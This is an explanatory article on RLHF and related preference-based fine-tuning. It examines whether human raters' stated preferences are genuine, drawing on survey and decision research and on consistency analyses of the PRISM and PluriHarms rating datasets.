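# Preference-based fine-tuning for safety and personalisation when people's stated preferences may not be genuine

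## What do preference-based training methods assume about the people they ask?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a trained AI model so that it produces more of the outputs people say they prefer. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They first pre-train these models to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased speech. Developers then fine-tune the model to make it more helpful, less harmful or better suited to a particular user.

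Nobody has a formula for a helpful or harmless answer, so developers ask people to judge answers. For many tasks, such as writing a poem, most people can pick the better of two attempts more easily than they can write a good one. Raters (many papers say "annotators" or "labelers") compare or score AI outputs for training or evaluation, and the training methods treat their replies as reports of preferences they already had. Behavioural scientists have found since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no view, or form a view while answering. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply that research to AI training and argue that raters' replies often do not reflect genuine preferences.

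### How RLHF works

The best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer has the model generate two or more outputs for the same prompt, such as a question a user might ask. The outputs differ because the model picks each word at random from the likely candidates. In the chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert advises using outputs from the model being trained or a close relative, because each model family has its own phrasing and comparisons of another family's text transfer less well.

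Raters then usually see two answers side by side and pick one, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no tie option, so a rater who saw no difference still had to record one. Lambert reports that Anthropic, like other developers, then labelled each answer only as chosen or rejected for training, which discarded how strongly the rater preferred one to the other.

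Other projects ask people to rate one item at a time. In PluriHarms, one of two research datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues analyse, people rated how harmful a prompt was on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers can turn ratings of outputs into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring output with a lower-scoring one for the same prompt. Whether people compare outputs directly or developers derive the comparison from ratings, the preferred output is only better than the one it was paired with, and both may be wrong.

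Where several raters have judged the same pair, the developer has to combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. Coyne counts this as a step of its own. The results go into a reward model, a second model that learns from the human judgments to give any output a score, including outputs no rater has ever seen. In the last step the AI model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Formally, the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

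$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's output and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training can push the model towards odd text that scores well only because it is very different from anything people judged.

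Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the main alternative, uses the same kind of comparisons but skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the AI model directly to raise the probability of each chosen output relative to the rejected one, compared with the probabilities the starting model gave them.

### From choices to scores

A comparison yields a choice, and a reward model has to yield a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that people prefer output A to output B depend only on the difference between their scores:

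$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises a loss over all the recorded choices. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen output and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for a single choice is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

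Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 3.0 and B a score of 0.8. The gap is 2.2, and $\sigma(2.2)$ is about 0.90, so the model predicts that about 9 in 10 people will choose A. The loss is about 0.11 if the next rater chooses A and about 2.3 if the rater chooses B, in which case the fitting procedure narrows the gap. Over many choices, the gap settles where the predicted share matches the observed share. If raters choose A 90 times out of 100, the gap settles at $\ln(90/10)$, or about 2.2.

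If raters split evenly between A and B, the two get the same score, whether half the raters firmly want A and half firmly want B or all of them guessed.

The formula also ties comparisons to one another. If A scores 2.2 higher than B and B scores 2.2 higher than C, then A must score 4.4 higher than C, so nearly 99 people in 100 should choose A over C. No set of scores can reproduce a circle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, connects the single score with a theorem from the 1940s, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of one number, their utility. One axiom, completeness, requires a person to prefer one of any two options or regard them as equally good. Another, transitivity, rules out the circle. Lambert thinks essentially none of the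 axioms holds in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one.

That is a strong statement, and a reward model can be useful even if the axioms don't hold exactly. How far people's answers depart from the assumptions, and on which questions, matters more than whether they depart at all.

### One standard or many

Developers use these methods for safety and for personalisation, which put different demands on raters. Safety tuning aims at one standard for all users, covering which requests the model should refuse and what it should leave out of an answer. The standard often comes from harm ratings, with the average or majority judgment deciding whether a prompt counts as harmful. Some models do treat users differently. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, describes training the model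 so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. But the company decides when this stricter standard applies, regardless of the user's tastes.

Personalisation has a different target for each user. One programmer wants bare code and another wants every line explained, and a compromise serves neither. In the notation above, the single score $r(x,y)$ becomes a separate score for each person. A personalised system therefore has to learn from each user's own answers, which are usually far fewer than a pool of raters would provide, and it cannot simply rely on other people's answers to cancel out that user's accidental errors.

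Whether a safety rater needs to have a preference at all may depend on the rater's role, and Coyne separates three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions give the developer a reason to act. The wording of the task can favour one role over another. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first, while a question about what the system should be able to produce suggests the third.

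How much an unreliable answer matters depends on the rater's role. A rater who applies company policy needs to understand the policy, but their personal views are hardly relevant, and the designers may overrule any mistake. A rater who stands in for the public needs to have a view on the question, since otherwise there is nothing to represent. Personalisation is the most vulnerable to unreliable answers, because the user's own preference is the only thing it is meant to capture.

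### Three assumptions

Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions in the standard procedure: that each person has a preference about the output in front of them, that the rating task captures it, and that combining raters' conflicting answers recovers the true signal.

These assumptions are reasonable for some tasks. If only one of two answers names the capital of France correctly, raters understand the question in the same way, they would give the same reply next week, and a simple choice between the answers records what they think. Disagreement then comes mostly from slips, which averaging removes if they fall equally on both sides. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks are of this kind, particularly those with a clear difference in quality. They doubt the assumptions for open-ended or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, emotionally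 supportive or harmful. If the wording of a question nudges most raters into the same error, averaging their replies does not remove it.

Researchers have already done a good deal of work on the third assumption. Pluralistic alignment starts from the observation that people disagree about values for legitimate reasons, so a majority label can erase a minority's view. Its proposals include reward models that predict a spread of opinion instead of one score, and separate reward models for different users. These proposals address how to combine or represent preferences, but they don't address the first two assumptions.

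Two raters might disagree about whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on assisted dying. A pluralistic method can keep both answers and serve each person accordingly, which improves on a majority vote if their views really differ. But if one of them would have answered differently on another day, the method has kept a chance answer and based that person's profile on it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should establish what the answers measure before, or at least while, refining how they use them.

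### Where human preference data still matter

As of 2026, human preferences are one of several sources of training signal. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the view that human feedback will matter less as developers rely more on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and on synthetic supervision, where other models provide the training signal. AI systems also do much of the comparing that people used to do. Human raters are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks, and says that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

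Developers can't use automatically checked rewards where no program can verify the answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Lambert says developers turn to preferences in such cases. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, preference-based supervision remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Preference-based evaluation has also become a business. Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell testing to companies, according to figures in Lambert's lecture. Developers who use AI feedback still depend on people to the extent that they check their AI judges against human ratings.

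The laboratories' own documents show that preference data are still in use but give few details. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* for Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training text. It does not specify whether people or AI systems supplied the preferences. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to users' settings, and that its vendors and experienced professionals create data for it. The summary has no separate entry for preference comparisons. It also lists synthetic data from earlier GPT models. Specialised models, some from third parties, may generate further examples for purposes including safety and evaluation.

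According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore have to study raters mostly through research datasets, and can only estimate how well the findings apply to large companies' internal data.

### Four kinds of answer

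An elicited preference is any answer someone gives when asked to rate an output or say which of several they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues sort these answers into four kinds, which differ in how much they reveal about the person.

A genuine preference stays the same over time and across equivalent questions, and it fits the person's other judgments and choices. For example, someone genuinely prefers tea to coffee if they say so now, say so again in a month, and order tea when both are on the menu. A genuine preference need not be strong or deeply considered.

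A constructed preference is one that a person forms while being asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. A couple choosing paint for a hallway may pick a warm yellow if the shop assistant has just mentioned cosiness, and white if the assistant has just mentioned dark winters. Both considerations matter to the couple, so their choice carries some information about what they care about, but it can change with the conversation.

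A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question. A passer-by asked to rate the town hall's accounting software out of ten may well say six out of politeness, and could say three a month later. The line between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is blurred, and Ghafouri and colleagues draw it by whether the item's content offered any plausible basis for a preference.

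A measurement artefact is an answer that the task itself produces. For example, a delighted hotel guest might give a 1, thinking it is the top mark when the form means it as the lowest, and so record the opposite of their opinion. Repeating the question can expose this mistake if the guest reads the form properly the second time, but it will not expose a consistent difference in interpretation. If a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "practical", the rater will give the same answers every time. Those answers will be genuine preferences about something the developer did not ask.

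## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the American political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse drew on a survey in which the same Americans answered the same political questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse had no matching interviews with politicians, but estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

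People can change their minds, so unstable answers alone don't prove that they had no opinion. Converse relied instead on the pattern of the changes. Answers in the first interview predicted answers in the third as well as answers in the second did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the second interview should have been the better predictor, because less time had passed. Converse thought this pattern could plausibly come only from a mixture of people who held a fixed opinion and people who answered at random each time.

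If a share $s$ of people hold fixed opinions and the rest answer by coin toss, the share who take the same side twice is $s + (1-s)/2$. If that share is 13 in 20, $s$ is 0.3, so 70% of the sample would be answering by coin toss. A quarter of these people would still give the same answer three times in a row. They would make up 17.5% of the whole sample and more than a third of everyone who looked perfectly consistent.

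The two-group model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electrical power. It fitted the others less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had really changed its mind on those. People's attachment to a political party was far more stable than their position on any policy. But people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave answers about it that were almost as stable as their party loyalty.

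### An answer as a sample of considerations

Converse's two groups leave out people who hold many conflicting views on a question. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people are in this position on most political issues. They looked at Americans who answered the same questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services twice in 1980, six months apart. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

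Their explanation is that most people have reasons, or considerations, for favouring each side of an issue. When someone asks them a question, they average over the considerations in mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, although people are more likely to think of something they have thought about recently.

Suppose a city resident is asked whether to ban cars from the centre. She holds seven considerations in favour, including cleaner air, less noise and safer streets for her children, and three against: deliveries, access for disabled visitors and lost sales for shops. When she is asked, three of the ten come to mind at random, and she supports the ban if at least two of them favour it. This is true of 98 of the 120 possible sets of three, so she says yes about 82% of the time. If she is asked on two separate days, her answers will differ about 30% of the time,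 even though none of her ten considerations has changed.

In the same example, an earlier question can shift her answer. If the interviewer has just asked about deliveries, that objection is certain to be in her mind, and the chance of a yes falls to 58%. She always says no if two objections are already in her mind, but always says yes if she takes the time to think of all ten considerations.

Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who, in May, emphatically wanted more government services and spending because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. This was part of a 1987 study in which interviewers asked 457 people about three policies and what was on their minds, then interviewed 360 of them again a month later. Of the people asked to discuss the ideas in each question before answering it, roughly three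 quarters showed some ambivalence.

The other participants answered first and then reported what had gone through their minds. These reports correlated with their answers at about 0.7, as the theory requires. The correlation is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because people may answer from an opinion they formed long ago and then think of reasons that fit it. Zaller and Feldman accept that the correlation cannot show which explanation is right.

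The theory does explain why the order of questions can change people's answers, which random answering cannot. During the Cold War, 37% of Americans in one survey were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, the figure rose to 73%. People answering at random would have split evenly both times. The first question evidently made people think about fairness, and many then applied it to the second.

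### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In both of these accounts, chance decides much of what people say. Psychologists who study choices between bets found a more orderly kind of inconsistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
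- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. Yet 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

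Carelessness alone would not produce this result. If it were the only cause, the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, should have been about as common. That reversal made up 3% of all responses, while the one Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted made up 43%. The students also did not regard the two bets as equally good. Most never used the mildest rating for the strength of their preference, and they rated their preferences just as strong when they went on to reverse them.

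The bets in this experiment were imaginary. In another, 14 students received lengthy individual instructions, saw every bet three times and played for real money. Eleven of them still reversed at least some of their preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. The effect shrank when students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it, largely because they priced the long shots lower.

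Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people work out each answer. A price has to be in dollars, and the prize is already in dollars, so people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. This hardly matters for the safe bet, where a fair price is only five cents below the $4 prize, but it inflates the price of the long shot, where a fair price is about $12 below the prize. Students' selling prices for the long shots were on average $3.56 above what the bets were worth. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. People can compare the odds directly, and the difference between 99% and 33% stands out. One student said that the long shot's value had changed because it "wasn't being compared with something".

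Slovic later extended this account into a general theory in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people don't have a complete ranking of options for a question to reveal. They build a preference when they need one. The form of the question makes some features easier to use than others, and people give those features extra weight, combine them by some simple rule and report the result. Someone who builds a preference this way can give the same answer whenever the question takes the same form, but a different answer when the form changes. Repeating a question in the same form will therefore detect people who answer at random, but may well miss constructed preferences.

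### The same choice in other words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman kept the form of the question the same and changed only the description of the options. They asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option.

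Each student saw only one version, so the experiment does not show which students would have answered the other version differently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording, and that each additional life counts for less than the one before. If we use the square root as a simple model of this, saving 200 people is worth $\sqrt{200}$, about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth $\sqrt{600}/3$, about 8.2, so the certain option scores higher. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths come to −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths comes to about −16.3, so the gamble scores higher. A person can therefore apply the same rule to both versions and still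 reverse their choice.

The theory gives no reason to treat either answer as the real preference, and a developer who used only one wording would not know that the other would have produced a different answer.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In all these experiments, the inconsistency appears when someone compares two answers. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that people can also give answers that agree well with one another but rest on an arbitrary starting point. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. Some of the purchases could actually go through.

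Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They had a clear idea which product was better but very little idea what either was worth in dollars.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. If the first price they consider falls inside the range, almost anything can tip the decision. But once they have decided, they remember the decision and keep their later answers consistent with it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine can hardly offer $20 for a better one.

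One experiment tested whether experience removes the influence of a previously considered price by paying 132 people to listen to an unpleasant noise. Everyone heard a sample first. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and a third group saw no price. Over nine rounds, those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents. The gap did not close with repetition. Within each group, people sensibly asked for more money to hear a longer noise. Across all three groups, the average price rose from about 28 cents for ten seconds to 66 cents for a minute.

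An outsider who saw only one group's prices would mistake them for a stable preference. An auction strengthened this false impression, because people's bids moved towards those of others who had started from the same arbitrary price. But the size of the effect is in doubt. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the experiment with common consumer goods in 2012, they found that the starting number had only very weak effects.

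People may also adjust what they like to fit what they have chosen. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A rater whose choices are consistent all afternoon may therefore have started with clear preferences or formed them while rating the first few items.

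Asking people for their reasons may not be a reliable way to tell the difference. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

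Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The detection rate rises to at most 26% if we also count participants who said afterwards that they had suspected something. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. They explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence and detail as the ones they had. Some named features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the swapped photo was not smiling.

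Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Researchers have since looked for it in more important decisions, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* covers investments and pensions. The effect shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a preference existed before the question. It does not show that the first choice was arbitrary, because a person may have found one face more attractive and then lost track of which it was.

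### The case that the preference comes first

Achen (1975) made the strongest reply to Converse, using Converse's own data. Achen argued that survey questions and their answer categories are vague, so people with steady opinions choose different answers from one interview to the next. After estimating and correcting for this vagueness, Achen attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the questions rather than the respondents.

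To see how one set of answers can support both conclusions, suppose that each answer is a fixed true opinion plus an independent random error. The correlation between answers from any two interviews is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{opinion})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{opinion}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The formula does not include time, so answers in the first interview predict those in the third as well as answers in the second do. Converse inferred random answering from this same pattern. The pattern rules out gradual change, but it fits both a population in which some people answer at random and the rest hold firm opinions, and one in which everyone has an opinion that a bad questionnaire measures imprecisely.

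If errors are independent, averaging several questions on one subject should remove most of them. When single answers correlate at 0.4 across two interviews, averages of ten equally good questions should correlate at about 0.87. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder combined many survey questions on each broad area of policy. The combined scores were far more stable than the single answers, and nearly as stable as party loyalty. They also found little difference in stability between people who knew a lot about politics and people who knew little, which is hard to reconcile with Converse's view that an uninformed public answers at random. Other researchers have found differences between these groups, though often small ones.

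This is good evidence that most people's answers reflect something stable, but it is less clear that this is an opinion on the question. The resident with seven considerations for the car ban and three against would also look steady if many of her answers were averaged, because the average would reflect the balance of her considerations. Zaller and Feldman object that "measurement error" makes up half or more of the variation in typical answers, and that people who defend this explanation rarely say where the error comes from. Vague questions are one source, and shifting considerations could be another. Independent errors also cannot explain why students' reversals on the bets were almost all in one direction, or why so many answers changed when outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved.

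The economist Charles Plott offered a different defence in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He accepted that people often choose impulsively and inconsistently in an unfamiliar setting, but argued that with practice, real incentives and feedback on how their choices turn out, they find out what they want and their choices settle. On this view, people in most laboratory experiments are still at the start of that process. Plott knew that incentives alone were not enough, because preference reversals had persisted in experiments that he and David Grether ran in 1979 to discredit the findings on them.

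Some details of the earlier experiments support Plott's view. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed their preferences while playing for real money, and pointed out the inconsistency. Six changed some of their answers after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter showed how someone could take their money by selling them the long shot at the high price they had put on it, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred to play, and buying that bet back for less. The other two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

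The noise experiment is less favourable to Plott, since people heard the sound and received real money, yet their prices still did not converge. But the test was imperfect. People who asked for high prices sold less of their time and so heard the noise less often, 2.8 times on average compared with 4.5 for those who had started from 10 cents. Nobody told participants whether they had struck a good bargain, and the session lasted about 25 minutes, so they got much less feedback than someone who buys coffee every morning for a year.

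Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer decisions, argued in 2008 that some preferences are inherent. A person can be disposed to like something before anyone asks about it, and may not know this until they try it. Someone who has never tasted cardamom can only guess whether they would like it, and their guess will depend on how the question describes it. But if they like it at the first mouthful and every time afterwards, the question did not create that preference. Someone's answers can therefore be unstable before they try something, even if they have a stable preference that experience will reveal.

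The political research has a similar gap. Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. Experimenters also tend to use options that are hard to choose between. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets on average value, and a choice between $5 and $50 would not have produced many reversals. The results show that preferences can depend on the question, but not how often they do when the question wasn't designed to have that effect.

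### When answers should be stable

The two sides agree more about when to expect stable answers than about what produces them. Both expect familiarity to help. Plott and Simonson hold that experience uncovers a preference. Zaller and Feldman hold that someone who has thought a lot about an issue has more considerations in mind at once, so the average of those considerations varies less, unless they are evenly balanced. But the person has to be familiar with the judgment as well as the object. The business students knew what wine and chocolates were, but still struggled to price them. A rater who reads chatbot answers every day may be just as unsure what separates a 60 from a 75 on a harmfulness scale.

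Feedback should help if it carries information about the person's own interests. Someone who follows a chatbot's recipe finds out whether the dinner was good and can judge the next recipe better. In the noise auction, people instead saw what others had bid, which made their answers more alike but no less arbitrary. Telling raters how often they agree with their colleagues could have the same effect.

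Concrete options help most when people can see them side by side. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 students made two decisions about money, and 73% picked a combination that was strictly worse than another available one. When 86 others saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. Comparing two AI outputs has this advantage over rating a single output. It doesn't guarantee consistent preferences, since the bets that people ranked one way when choosing and another way when pricing were also concrete.

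The fourth condition is that people judge by a single criterion. In the noise experiment, only the duration varied, and people reliably asked for more money to endure a longer sound. The bets differed in both odds and prizes, so people's ranking depended on how much weight they gave each, and the form of the question could change those weights. Achen's argument also supports asking about one clearly defined quality, because that leaves less room for vagueness. On either view, raters who only have to say which of two summaries contains more factual errors should therefore be fairly consistent.

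The two views lead to different predictions when a question is clearly worded but concerns an unfamiliar matter where several values conflict, such as whether a chatbot should tell a grieving user that their plan is unwise. If vague wording causes most of the instability, defining the criterion carefully should make people's answers stable. But if people have to construct the preference as they answer, their answers will keep changing with the considerations they have in mind, however well the developer writes the question.

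## Do raters of AI answers repeat their own judgments?

Researchers cannot tell from a single rating whether the rater had a preference. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer 70 out of 100 may hold a settled view, have formed one a few seconds earlier, or have dragged the slider somewhere plausible. To tell these cases apart, researchers need at least two judgments from the same person that ought to match. Most preference datasets don't contain such pairs, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

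### Four checks on a rater

Ghafouri and colleagues define four kinds of consistency. The simplest is test–retest consistency, which they call temporal consistency. Write $r_a(x,c)$ for the answer that rater $a$ gives to item $x$ under condition $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\mathrm{rep}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\mathrm{rep}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r_a(x,c_1) = r_a(x,c_2)\,\big]$$

Here $X_{\mathrm{rep}}$ is the set of repeated items, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two occasions, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The result is the share of repeated items that the rater answered the same way both times. A rater who chose between two outputs by tossing a coin would have a share near 0.5.

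Framing consistency uses the same formula, but $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two wordings of the same question. For order consistency, they are the two orders in which a pair of outputs can appear. A rater who always picks the output on the left will have perfect test–retest consistency if the outputs keep their positions, but an order consistency of zero.

Cross-item consistency does not require a repeated item:

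$$\mathrm{Cross}_a = \mathrm{Corr}_{x,x' \in X_{\mathrm{dim}}}\big(r_a(x),\, r_a(x')\big)$$

The set $X_{\mathrm{dim}}$ contains different items that concern the same value, such as privacy. Someone who cares about privacy should object both to a chatbot that helps a user track a partner's phone and to one that helps a user read a colleague's email. A low correlation between a rater's judgments of these items suggests that the rater has no general position on privacy, even if they give each item exactly the same rating when asked again.

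Few people hit the same point twice on a 100-point scale, so Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as a match if they are close, for example within 15 points. With that margin, a rater who placed the slider at random would still match about 28% of the time. Short tests are also unreliable. Someone who guesses on two-way choices has a 31% chance of matching on at least three of four repeated items, but only a 2% chance of matching on at least 15 of 20. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater.

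Low test–retest consistency has been read as a sign of non-attitudes, and low framing consistency as a sign of constructed preferences. The first inference is shaky because, in Zaller and Feldman's account, people with many conflicting considerations also change their answers between occasions.

### Consistent answers to a different question

A rater can pass all four checks and still not judge the quality the developer wants judged. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will read it that way next month, under an equivalent wording, in either order and across different items.

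Psychologists who design tests say a question has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying view give the same answers, whatever group they belong to. Analysts can look for violations with differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether people from two groups with similar overall scores answer particular items differently. For example, two groups might give chatbot answers the same average helpfulness score, but one group might score answers that comfort the user without informing them 30 points lower than the other does. That would suggest that the two groups understand "helpful" differently.

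The method requires data about the raters and several items for each quality. It only detects differences between groups, so it would miss a misreading that everyone shared. It also can't establish whether the groups read the word differently or read it the same way but disagree about the value of comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

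Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, offer a way to check individual judgments when people score several criteria and also give an overall score. Their method learns how evaluators as a group turn the criteria into an overall score, assuming only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. It can then flag anyone whose overall score is far from the one evaluators would normally give for the same criterion scores. Kitch and Shah applied the method to reviews for ICLR 2026, an AI research conference. Under a simplified model of the review process, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if all reviewers weighed the criteria the same way.

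Raters of AI answers could likewise score accuracy, completeness and warmth alongside helpfulness. People judge AI answers by different criteria. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 mostly technical users what they look for, and 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own way of working. Giving these criteria unusual weights may be an error for a safety rater who is supposed to follow a policy, but when an assistant is meant to suit a particular user, that user's weights are part of the preference.

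### Two datasets that allow a test

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets in which the same person sometimes rated similar material more than once. Neither dataset was designed to test whether people repeat their own judgments.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and 1,396 of them held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw up to four answers from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the score to the participant. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each later turn.

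In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans read the same 150 prompts in random order and rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each one helpfully and accurately.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts using a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

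By this measure, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated each rater's rate of inconsistency, and the median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. A rater who placed the slider at random would be inconsistent on about 72% of pairs, so the PRISM median would be alarming if the pairs really were repeats.

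The average difference between scores and the median rater's 56.4% probably come from a pool of 43,933 pairs in PRISM rather than from the 683. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 24,138 pairs in this larger pool, or 55%, were inconsistent, at the same similarity cut-off they used for the 683. They put the average difference at 23.7 points across all candidate pairs. If 547 of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by at least 63 points on average to produce that figure, but the 44 of them that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely differ by only 35.

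PRISM's design suggests that most pairs in that pool are different answers to the same message. Participants seldom sent the same message twice (26,673 of 27,172 were unique), but each opening message received several answers, and pairing the answers to each one gives roughly 42,000 pairs with identical prompts. If these make up most of the 43,933, the 55% mainly reflects people giving different scores to different answers, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to do. The 56.4% would then be very weak evidence of whether raters repeat their own judgments.

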